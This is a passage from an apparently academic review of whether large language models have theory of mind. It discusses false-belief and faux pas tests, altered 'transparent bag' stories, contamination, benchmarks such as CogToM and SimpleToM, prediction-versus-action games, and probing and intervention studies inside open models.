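In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The most important question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but they usually replied that the story didn't give enough information about what Lisa knew. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

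Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew. They might have generated several possibilities without being able to rank them. Or they might have ranked ignorance as the most likely but not given a definite answer, perhaps because of safeguards that developers add. To decide between these, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time, which supports the third explanation.

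In the faux pas test, "no" is always the right answer to the question about whether the speaker knew, so a model that always attributes ignorance gets full marks. The researchers suspect that this bias explains why LLaMA2-70B outscored people, with a perfect score in all but one run. Its advantage proved illusory when they varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. The question about likelihood has the same weakness if the speaker is ignorant in every story, so GPT-4's perfect score on it means little without the stories in which the speaker's knowledge varied.

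### Stories with the false belief removed

Ullman changed Kosinski's stories so that the character should no longer have a false belief. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam reads the label and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", giving that word a probability of 99 per cent.

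In Ullman's version, the bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam again finds it and reads the label, but the right answer is now "popcorn", because she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent and "popcorn" 0 per cent.

Ullman made similar changes to a transfer story. In the original, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. For the other altered stories, the table shows how GPT-3.5 completed sentences about what each character believes.

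| Change to the story | What the character should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sam cannot read | Nothing based on the label | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | The bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | The bag holds popcorn | 87% |
| The basket and box become a glass chest and a transparent box | The cat is in the box | 94% |
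| The cat sits *on* the basket and then *on* the box, and John looks around | The cat is on the box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | The cat is in the box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the box | 99% |

GPT-3.5 failed both the story about the friend and the one about the phone call. These two are the most relevant to the logical problem, because a rule about lines of sight can't give the right answer to them.

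Some of the stories are a little unfair. The one about Mark includes the statement that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away. This is true, since Mark moved the cat before he left, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that Mark doesn't know where the cat is.

GPT-3.5's answers about the transparent bag were also inconsistent with each other. Ullman gave it a second unfinished passage, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and "loves eating" something. Here "popcorn" was the likelier ending, by 58 per cent to 36. Taken together, the answers imply that Sam thinks the bag holds chocolate and is delighted because she loves popcorn, which no sensible combination of belief and desire would explain. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported "chocolate" as the likelier ending here too, but he later found that an accidental double space before a sentence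 had changed the model's answer.

Ullman argued that a few such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine solves a hundred small multiplication problems but fails on 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99 per cent of the way to multiplying. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, because people judging whether somebody has a mind consider how the behaviour came about as well as the behaviour itself. For example, it would be rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but we can ignore a recorded message that does so. Children receive far less language than a model does and are probably built differently, so a test can be valid for children while a machine's success on it remains doubtful evidence of theory of mind.

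This reply avoids the dilemma but leaves open what evidence would be enough to attribute theory of mind to a machine. Ullman accepts that a computer could in principle have it, but he recommends starting from a strong presumption that language models do not, partly because people readily see minds where there are none.

Shapira and colleagues (2023) then systematically tested altered versions of Kosinski's stories. Their paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered 18.8 per cent of the transparent-container stories correctly, as Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) report in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50 per cent, so both models tended to choose the answer that matched the label.

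### Seeing, recognising and believing

Pi and colleagues spelled out one step of the reasoning at a time to find out whether models fail the transparent-container stories because they reason poorly about minds or about transparency. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. They ask the model whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They collected 20 answers to each version of each story.

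| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, then looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining that the container was see-through made no difference, so the word "transparent" was probably not GPT-4's main problem. Its accuracy rose to 90 per cent only when the story stated that Anna recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues checked whether any extra sentence would have helped as much. When Anna recognised what the *label* said, GPT-4 got 27 per cent right, and when she *visualised* what was inside, it got 56 per cent. The extra length and the mention of a mental state therefore explain only part of the improvement.

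The corrected stories were no closer to Kosinski's originals than the uncorrected ones, so Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was doing more than matching superficial patterns. It could infer what Anna liked from her delight and from information about what she had recognised. But they thought its theory of mind was less robust than a person's, because people make the missing inference for themselves.

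Keller and Eisenmann interpret the result more favourably, attributing many of the errors to the models' limited knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. This explanation fits the results poorly. Telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside the bag supplied the missing physical fact but didn't help. GPT-4 did better when told that Anna *recognised* the ice cream, which very nearly states her belief. Inferring that someone who looks at a thing knows what it is requires psychological knowledge, and the chimpanzee experiments largely tested whether animals can make that inference.

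Human performance offers a stronger defence of the models. Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people stories with Ullman's kinds of alteration, and they failed half of them, so the alterations are evidently less trivial than they look. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether the people and the models had followed the familiar story out of habit or had overlooked a physical detail such as transparency. A failure on one of these stories therefore doesn't prove that a system lacks the concept of belief.

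All of these results come from GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4 released in 2023, and reviews from 2026 still rely on them when they describe models as fragile. Newer models may well pass most of the altered stories, but success would be hard to interpret because Ullman's have been public since February 2023 and could be in the models' training data.

### Training on the test

*Contamination* occurs when material from a test gets into a model's training data. In the simplest case, the model has memorised the item and its answer. Keller and Eisenmann report contamination as an objection to Strachan and colleagues' study, which used many published tests that were probably in GPT-4's training data.

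GPT-4 hadn't just memorised the wording of the tests. Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for every publicly available test, keeping the logic of the originals but changing the content. The models still answered nearly all the new false-belief items correctly, and GPT-4 showed no significant difference between old and new items on the other tests. Only GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas stories, and it had done badly on the old ones too.

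A model could still have learned the plot, in which someone puts an object down and leaves, somebody else moves it, and the answer is the place where it was first put. Changing the names and objects doesn't rule this out, because the same behaviour rule fits every story with that structure. Altered stories help because the familiar answer is wrong in them. Contamination makes standard items easier and altered ones harder, at least until the altered stories also enter the training data. Ullman apologised in a footnote for probably causing that problem for future researchers.

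Z. Chen and colleagues (2024) built ToMBench from scratch, with eight kinds of task. GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people. This suggests that contamination may have raised models' scores on published tests somewhat, but new tests can also be harder for other reasons.

Gandhi and colleagues (2023) created the stories in their BigToM test from a causal template, in which what a character perceives leads to a belief, and the belief and a desire lead to an action. A language model can fill in the details of each story. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists BigToM as a multiple-choice test written partly by template and partly by AI.

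Such a template makes it easy to produce matched controls. Suppose a gardener wants to water her seedlings and has seen that her watering can is full. Somebody then empties it, and she notices in one version but not in the other. The two stories differ only in what she perceives, so a model can't answer both correctly with one fixed response, and neither story includes an unusual container that could affect its answer. Ullman was wary of such generators because a developer could train a model on a vast number of their stories. The model would then do better on later stories, but this wouldn't show whether it had acquired theory of mind or had just covered the space of possible examples more densely.

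### Models from 2025

The broadest recent test is *CogToM*, by Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026). It contains 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, based on 46 kinds of task, many of them from developmental psychology. The researchers tested 22 models, from the Llama 2 models of 2023 to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. The oldest answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered more than 80 per cent correctly.

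On the kinds of task used in earlier collections, the models' average accuracy was between 90 and 100 per cent for many of the questions, so these tests no longer distinguish well between good models. Results varied much more on the newly added tasks. Average accuracy was around 60 per cent on the Yummy-yucky Task, which tests whether a child understands that others can like what she dislikes, compared with 95 per cent on stories in which one person has several desires. Models also did considerably worse on second-order false beliefs (what one character thinks another believes) than on ordinary ones.

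The models did worst on questions about what someone else perceives. Their median accuracy was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. They must often have chosen a particular wrong answer rather than guessed, perhaps one that described the scene from the wrong point of view. They scored 80 to 95 per cent on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language. Tong and colleagues suggest that this contrast is an instance of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse.

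This weakness resembles GPT-4's trouble with the transparent container, but it may have a different cause. Some of the perception questions require imagining how a layout looks from another position, so a model could fail them because it reasons poorly about space, even if it understands that people believe what they see. The researchers also told the models to reply with only the letter of an option, which may have kept some of them from working through the layout in writing.

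For *CogToM*, Tong and colleagues used GPT-5.1, one of the models they tested, to draft most of the stories from expert-written examples and instructions. These stories are new, but they aren't independent of what GPT-5.1 has learned. Annotators then checked the stories, and where their answers differed from GPT-5.1's, an expert consulted them and revised or discarded the item. This probably removed many bad questions, but it may also have removed some that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong.

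In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models with two games instead of stories. The opponents were computer programs. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer's program adapts to its predictions of what the employee will do, so a good player has to consider how his own choices will affect those predictions.

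GPT-5 earned an average payoff of 26.6, about as much as people did. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned between 14 and 19. When the researchers told these three to predict the employer's next move before choosing their own, all three improved, and GPT-4.1 reached 27.8.

With the instruction, DeepSeek's payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini's from 14.2 to 22.4, yet only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often also earned more. Sohail and colleagues conclude that the instruction made the models reason better about the employer, but it may have helped partly by making them less repetitive and so harder for the employer's program to exploit.

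In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than people and adjusted its depth of reasoning to increasingly sophisticated opponents. These games show that a model can use predictions about another player to choose its own actions, which a story cannot show. However, a player can derive many behaviour rules from an opponent's past moves, and none of the opponents was mistaken about a fact that the player knew.

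Sohail and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2025, and the newest models in *CogToM* also date from late 2025. Comparable results for models released since mid-2026 do not seem to have appeared yet.

### The pull of one's own knowledge

People who know where an object is tend to overestimate how likely a mistaken person is to look there. Psychologists call this the *curse of knowledge*. Three-year-olds who say that Maxi will go to the drawer make a more extreme error in the same direction, and adults still make a slight one.

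Nutchanon Yongsatianchot discusses the curse of knowledge in language models in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Yongsatianchot asks in the title whether to describe the models as having perfect theory of mind or as missing human biases.

Psychologists designed the false-belief task to catch children who report the truth in place of someone's belief. In the altered stories, the older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, made the opposite error and attributed a false belief where there was none. A reader under the curse of knowledge would correctly say that Sam thinks the transparent bag holds popcorn. LLaMA2's apparent bias on faux pas, towards saying that the speaker did not know, was similar. The task can't detect a system that has learned to attribute a false belief in every story of this kind, which is why Kosinski's true-belief controls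 are so important for testing machines.

If a model lacks this human bias, that is some evidence that it reaches its answers differently from people. Strachan and colleagues say that people must hold back their own view of the facts to predict behaviour from somebody else's. A language model may have no comparable default to hold back, but that difference in computation wouldn't show that it lacks the concept of belief. The food-truck program, for example, has the concept by design, yet it shows no such bias when it knows what the student has seen. Alon and colleagues argue in their introduction that engineers too readily treat human biases as defects, since biases may save effort and help people trust one another.

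### What questions and answers can establish

Stories are best suited to testing *transfer*. They must be new to the model and vary how characters learn things as well as the names and objects. Researchers also need matched stories in which the character is right, and human scores on the same items. Kosinski's tasks had new wording and true-belief controls, and GPT-4 still missed a quarter of them in 2023. A current model that passed new stories involving sight, hearsay and memory, and did not attribute false beliefs to characters who knew the truth, would have shown much more than the ability to follow the Maxi plot. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models covered later, bears on how much of such a performance could come from patterns in text.

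These stories are much less useful for testing whether a model can combine beliefs and desires. In most of them, the desire is obvious and never changes. For example, John always wants his cat, so only his belief affects the answer. Stories like Anna's are better, because a model has to infer what she likes from both her belief and her delight. Even then, researchers cannot be sure that a combination is new to the model, because nobody can list all the pairs of beliefs and desires in its training text. Rabinowitz and colleagues, by contrast, controlled all the data ToMnet received.

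Related questions can provide some evidence about *two-way use*, as when GPT-3.5 gave incompatible answers about Sam. Most tests would miss such a conflict because they score each answer separately. SimpleToM, described in the next section, compares a model's answers about what a character knows with its predictions of what the character will do.

Answers alone reveal very little about *causal role*. Strachan and colleagues claimed only that the models' behaviour was "consistent with the outputs of mentalistic inference", meaning that the answers matched those such inference would produce, not that the models computed them in the same way. Suppose a new model answers that Sam believes the transparent bag holds popcorn. It may have represented what Sam sees and inferred her belief from that, or it may have learned that the word "transparent" reverses the usual answer. Further stories can make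 the second explanation less likely, but they can't show which state inside the model produced the answer.

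## Tests of whether predictions, explanations and actions fit together

An observer with a single model of an agent should give consistent answers to different questions about that agent. Researchers have tested language models for this consistency by asking them several questions about the same character, and by having them act on what they know about someone else.

### One model for predicting and interpreting

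*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) defines theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, with three properties. The model is *coherent* if it combines beliefs, desires and the costs of actions systematically. It is *abstract* if it works the same way when the surface details of a situation change, which is close to the test of transfer. It is *consistent* if it serves both to predict actions and to infer mental states, which is the test of two-way use. The model need not resemble a human one, so a system with odd ideas about people could still pass if it applied them everywhere.

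In their first task, ContainerWorld, a character such as Jason stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away in the opposite corner. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, which may be wrong, and he likes apples, oranges or both. Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which container he would open in all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his tastes and the true contents, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

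They compared these answers with the predictions of a rule-based program that weighs beliefs, desires and costs as people are thought to do, and with simpler versions that leave out one or more of the three. GPT-4o's answers matched the full program best. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a program that always answers "box" would match the full program 85 per cent of the time. Jason should cross the room to the basket only if he thinks the basket holds something he likes and the box doesn't, which is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and taste. But GPT-4o agreed with the full program more than with this simple one, and correctly predicted some of the walks to the basket.

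The second task, MovieWorld, has a counterpart to every situation in ContainerWorld, with waiting in place of walking. A visitor to a foreign film festival can go to a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each lasts two hours, so he can't see both. The films are action, romance or a mixture, and he has beliefs about their genres and likes at least one genre.

GPT-4o still agreed best with the full program, but less closely than before. The next best match was now a version that considers desires and costs but ignores beliefs. The probabilities GPT-4o gave to actions in ContainerWorld correlated at only 0.48 with those it gave to the matching actions in MovieWorld. When Muchovej and colleagues described an action and asked about the character's mental states, the correlation between the two settings was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires and 0.39 when GPT-4o inferred both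 together. If GPT-4o had used a single abstract model in both settings, the correlations should have been close to 1.

The tasks are not quite equivalent, though. Jason takes only one fruit, so if he dislikes oranges he can pick an apple out of a mixed box, but a visitor who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of a film. If he thinks the early film mixes the two and the later one is pure action, he might sensibly wait. The program predicts that he will go to the early film, just as it predicts that Jason will open the box. This affects only a few combinations of belief and taste, so it probably explains only part of the difference.

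Muchovej and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences agreed within each setting. Suppose that Jason likes only apples and thinks there are some in the basket. GPT-4o might give a probability of 0.9 that he will cross the room to the basket if he thinks the box holds only oranges, and 0.1 if he thinks it holds only apples. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand and Jason crosses the room, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 that he thinks the box holds oranges. An answer that he probably thinks it holds apples would contradict GPT-4o's own predictions. The researchers ran this calculation on GPT-4o's actual predictions and compared the results with its direct answers about mental states.

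Because a system might not reason by Bayes' rule, the researchers added a more lenient check. They tested whether GPT-4o would predict the same action from the mental state it had inferred from that action. Often several mental states would pass. On both measures and in both settings, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement they expected, and they describe its consistency as low. They conclude that it handles social questions without a unified model of how minds produce behaviour.

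They tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o released in May 2024. They collected the data that November, but the paper didn't appear until February 2026, when the model was nearly two years old. They expect other language models to perform similarly, because such models have trouble recovering causal models from statistical patterns, but they allow that larger ones might develop a theory of mind.

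### Knowing what a character knows and using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for a similar mismatch in 21 models, and later versions of their paper include GPT-5. Their test has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions about each story:

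- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see through a Pringles can. They cover ten kinds of situation in which one person lacks information, including second-hand sales, locked phones and health products. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid.

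Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether the act was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
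| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The last three are reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. They generally did better than the others, but GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both questions about behaviour.

Scores far below 50 per cent on the last question can't come from guessing. The models mostly judged Mary as if she knew the crisps were mouldy, in which case buying them would be unreasonable. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake about Maxi, but the older models made the opposite mistake with Ullman's transparent bag. So whether a language model ignores or exaggerates a character's point of view seems to depend on the kind of story and question.

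The high scores on the first question are somewhat suspect because every character in SimpleToM is unaware of the important fact, so a model that always answers "no" gets full marks. The same is true of the question about the speaker's knowledge in the faux pas stories. Gu and colleagues left out stories with true beliefs because a model could predict correctly in them from the facts alone. But without controls like Kosinski's, it is hard to tell how much of the gap arises because models fail to apply what they know about a character's awareness, and how much because always answering "no" helps only on the first question.

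Reminders help separate these possibilities. Before asking about behaviour, Gu and colleagues repeated the first question and the model's own answer in the prompt. Prediction accuracy rose from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent for GPT-4o and from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Judgements of reasonableness improved less evenly, to 84.1 per cent correct for Claude but only 42.2 for GPT-4o and 25.8 for Llama.

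General advice had much less effect. Telling the models to consider everybody's mental state changed their predictions by between −2.2 and +6.3 percentage points. When told to think step by step, all three models still scored below 40 per cent on reasonableness. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o reasoned through several steps and concluded that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, but none of the steps addressed how the neighbour could know about the snake.

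A more specific instruction, to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of, raised the reasonableness scores to between 77.8 and 86.7 per cent. Combined with the reminder, it raised each model's average over the three questions to between 94 and 97 per cent. These models could therefore connect awareness with behaviour when told to consider it, but they often failed to do so unprompted. That connection is central to explaining behaviour by reasons. Gu and colleagues tested only models without built-in reasoning this way, so it is unclear how much these prompts would help GPT-5.

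The models' accuracy also varied with the situation. They predicted behaviour well in stories about health products, possibly because developers train them to be careful about health. Llama, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged reasonableness somewhat better when something was hidden in a container, as in the Smarties task. Accuracy shouldn't depend this much on the topic if the models have a general concept of reasons, rather than a collection of rules learned from familiar kinds of story.

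### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In SimpleToM, the model only has to predict what someone else will do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested whether models use their predictions to choose their own actions. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. Most tests measure only the first, because researchers assume that anyone who can predict what a partner will do will use that prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for people but not for language models.

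Their simplest experiment was a game of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move for 100 rounds. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured adaptation by *regret*, the points a player could have earned with the best responses minus the points it earned. Against a partner that always plays rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player that chooses at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 point per round.

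Llama-2 70B correctly predicted 96.8 per cent of its partner's moves, but its regret was 0.97 per round, hardly better than random play. If it had always chosen the move that beats its prediction, its regret would have been only 0.048, because it would have lost an average of 1.5 points in the 3.2 per cent of rounds where its prediction was wrong and nothing in the others. A simple learning program that kept a table of which moves had worked well had a regret of 0.083. Riemer and colleagues found similar gaps between prediction and play in a cooperative game and in the prisoner's dilemma.

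A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs) showed the reverse. It predicted only 63.7 per cent of its partner's moves but had a regret of 0.074, slightly better than the table. Following its own predictions would have given it a regret of 0.544, so it apparently found the winning move without relying on the prediction it gave when asked. But it did not adapt to a rock-paper-scissors partner whose moves depended on the model's own, and its regret there was 0.91.

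The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch a "Knowing-Doing Gap" and takes it to show that language models do not reason self-consistently. The games support that description for the models tested, most of which were fairly old and open-weight. They are weaker evidence of whether a model understands reasons. A partner that always plays rock has no belief or desire worth inferring, and a player can predict it perfectly by assuming it will do the same again. A player can also adapt by repeating whatever has won so far, without representing the partner. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define functional theory of mind by performance and do not require an explicit model of anyone's mind.

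### Changing what somebody believes

To change somebody's beliefs, a player has to know what causes them. In 2025, Moore and colleagues introduced a test of "planning theory of mind", in which a language model has to persuade somebody by presenting facts over several steps of a conversation. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) presents a task without conversation, in which the model can influence beliefs only by moving people and objects or changing an object's properties.

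One example has three goals: Olivia must be in the cafeteria, the laptop must be in reception, and Olivia must believe that the laptop is in the break room. The solution is to move Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to reception while she can't see it. This is the Sally and Anne story from Anne's side, with the aim of giving Olivia a false belief. Harder tasks combine up to three sets of goals or concern what one person believes about another's belief.

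Slater and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks, 440 of which included a false belief. For each task, they also generated a story in which the goals were achieved and asked the models questions about it, such as where the laptop was and where Olivia thought it was. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. Forty people each did 15 of the action tasks by dragging pictures of the characters and objects around a screen. The table gives the percentage of false-belief tasks passed, calculated from the reported results. It omits two older Claude models, which almost never succeeded at the action tasks.

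| | Answered all the questions | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| People | not tested | 55 |

Three of the models had the gap between answering and acting that Riemer and colleagues described. GPT-5 did not, and it did better than the people. But its successes in the two versions were only loosely related. It brought about the beliefs in 82 per cent of the tasks on which it answered every question correctly (276 of 338), and in 73 per cent of those on which it got at least one wrong (74 of 102).

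If GPT-5 used the same model of belief in both versions, one might expect its results in the two to be more closely related. But the difference could also be due to the tasks, because the questions concerned a ready-made story, while GPT-5 could choose its own way of reaching the goals when it acted and may have found a simpler sequence of events. Slater and colleagues do not know why GPT-5 differed from the other models, but suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at tasks in that format.

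GPT-5's success is good evidence that it can plan using information about who has seen what, but weaker evidence that it has a full concept of belief. The characters believe only what they have observed and never draw their own conclusions, as the instructions to the human participants stated. A planner could therefore succeed on the simpler tasks by tracking registrations, the links between agents, objects and places that Butterfill and Apperly described. The characters also do whatever the model tells them to, so it never has to consider what they want.

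Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, turned the false-belief task into a choice of action that depends on how a listener understands a remark. A speaker asks, "Can you open the window?", but the handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, he should take the question as a request and explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, Lombardi and Lenci expect the listener to take the question literally, as asking whether the window will open despite the broken handle.

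Researchers ran 200 simulations in Concordia, a program in which language models play characters with separate memories. The model had to choose the listener's action from four options. Its accuracy was consistently low, and it did no better when the researchers told it what each character knew about the other's knowledge. They conclude that earlier successes on false-belief tasks may have come from memorised patterns.

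This is fairly weak evidence about language models in general. Lombardi and Lenci tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in November 2024, and did not give people the same choices. Some of their expected answers are debatable. When two people both know that a window handle is broken, a question about opening the window could easily be a joke or a request to fix the handle. A listener who knows the handle is broken should say so whatever the speaker believes, so some of the failures may have had nothing to do with inferring another person's belief. Ackerman's game of asking and telling, described in a later section, also requires a model to act on what others know.

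### Poor planning, awkward prompts and inconsistent people

A system might have a concept of reasons and still give inconsistent answers because it plans badly. Riemer and colleagues' data support this explanation of their results. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, they told Llama-3 70B what its partner was about to do, so it had nothing to predict. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, about the same as when it reasoned step by step without this information. Regret fell to 0.15 when they emphasised that it should maximise its reward. Most of the difficulty was therefore in choosing the winning response, not in understanding the partner. Poor planning could also explain why Claude and Gemini answered Slater and colleagues' questions well but often failed to bring about the intended beliefs, since they had to achieve every goal at once.

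Poor planning can't explain the SimpleToM results, because the model only reads two sentences and chooses between two answers. The wording of the questions might matter more, since a stray double space once changed GPT-3.5's answer about Sam. Gu and colleagues therefore tried several wordings of the question about reasonableness on Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. None of the three models scored above 30 per cent with any wording.

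Muchovej and colleagues' result is more vulnerable to this objection. GPT-4o may have had a general model of agents but applied it unreliably because the prompts about films differed from those about fruit. But people who use such a model can usually recognise the same problem in a new setting, which is what Muchovej and colleagues mean by abstractness. If GPT-4o's answers change whenever the setting does, it makes little practical difference whether it lacks the model or rarely uses it.

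People are inconsistent too. Gu and colleagues cite work by Ian Apperly in which adults had to select objects on another person's instructions and often chose one that this person couldn't see. The adults presumably knew that others can't see hidden objects, but didn't always use that knowledge. Near-perfect agreement may therefore be too strict a standard for judging whether a system has a concept of reasons. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a program that makes no mistakes, so their results don't show how consistent people would be across the fruit and film tasks. Slater and colleagues tested people, but only on the action tasks, so their results don't show whether people who answer correctly also act correctly.

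SimpleToM has the human baseline that best answers this objection. Gu and colleagues took five stories from each of the ten kinds of situation and collected a human answer to each of the three questions about each story, 150 in all. People were accurate on all three kinds of question, and their scores fell much less than the models' between stating what a character knows and judging what the character does. Ordinary human inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5's drop from 98.5 to 40.0 per cent.

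The human baseline is small, and it compares average scores on the three kinds of question, which is a looser measure than checking whether each person's three answers about the same story agree. It probably also overstates human performance somewhat, because Gu and colleagues had removed stories on which people were likely to differ, keeping only those in which all three annotators agreed on what an unaware character would do.

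## Measurements and interventions inside language models

To test whether an internal state causes a model's answer, researchers have to find that state and change it. They can do this only with models whose parameters the developers have published, so these studies do not cover GPT-5 or most of the other strongest models.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the end of a story can depend on anything that came before. The model computes its answer from the activations at the last token.

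### Reading a belief and changing it

Researchers can look for a belief inside a model by *probing*. They train a linear probe, like those of Labash and colleagues, to predict a character's beliefs from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, so changing the activations that the probe reads may not change the model's behaviour.

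In an *intervention*, researchers change some of the model's activations while it is running and see whether its answer changes. They may set the activations to zero, push them in a chosen direction or replace them with activations from another story. Only an intervention directly tests whether the activations affect the answer. A probe can succeed even if they don't, because the activations it reads and the model's answer may both depend on the same words in the story.

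Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They took their stories from BigToM. In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers added a statement about what the jug contains, then trained probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

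Many attention heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most had no information about Noor's view, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with over 80 per cent accuracy. Detecting the words "does not see" wouldn't be enough to do this, because whether Noor would agree depends on both what she saw and what the statement says. The model must have combined the two by the end of the text, though it might not have used the result.

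To find out, Zhu and colleagues chose the attention heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activations in various directions. The table shows the model's resulting accuracy, in percent, on questions about a character's belief.

| Direction of the push | Character is right | Character is mistaken | Both versions of the story correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
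| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "true in reality" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "true for the character but not in reality" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The random push had almost no effect, so the improvement did not come from merely disturbing the model. But the successful push was the same for every story. It may have worked by offsetting a general bias towards reality, so that the model's answers depended more often on what Noor saw.

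In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised accuracy from 47 to 74 per cent when the character was mistaken, but lowered it from 73 to 63 per cent when the character was right. The share of cases in which the model answered both versions correctly barely changed, from 37 to 38 per cent. These figures mean that, after the push, it got exactly one version right in about 61 per cent of cases, as it would if it often gave the same answer whether or not the character had seen the change. The push had mainly made the model more likely to attribute false beliefs.

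### How a model looks up what a character believes

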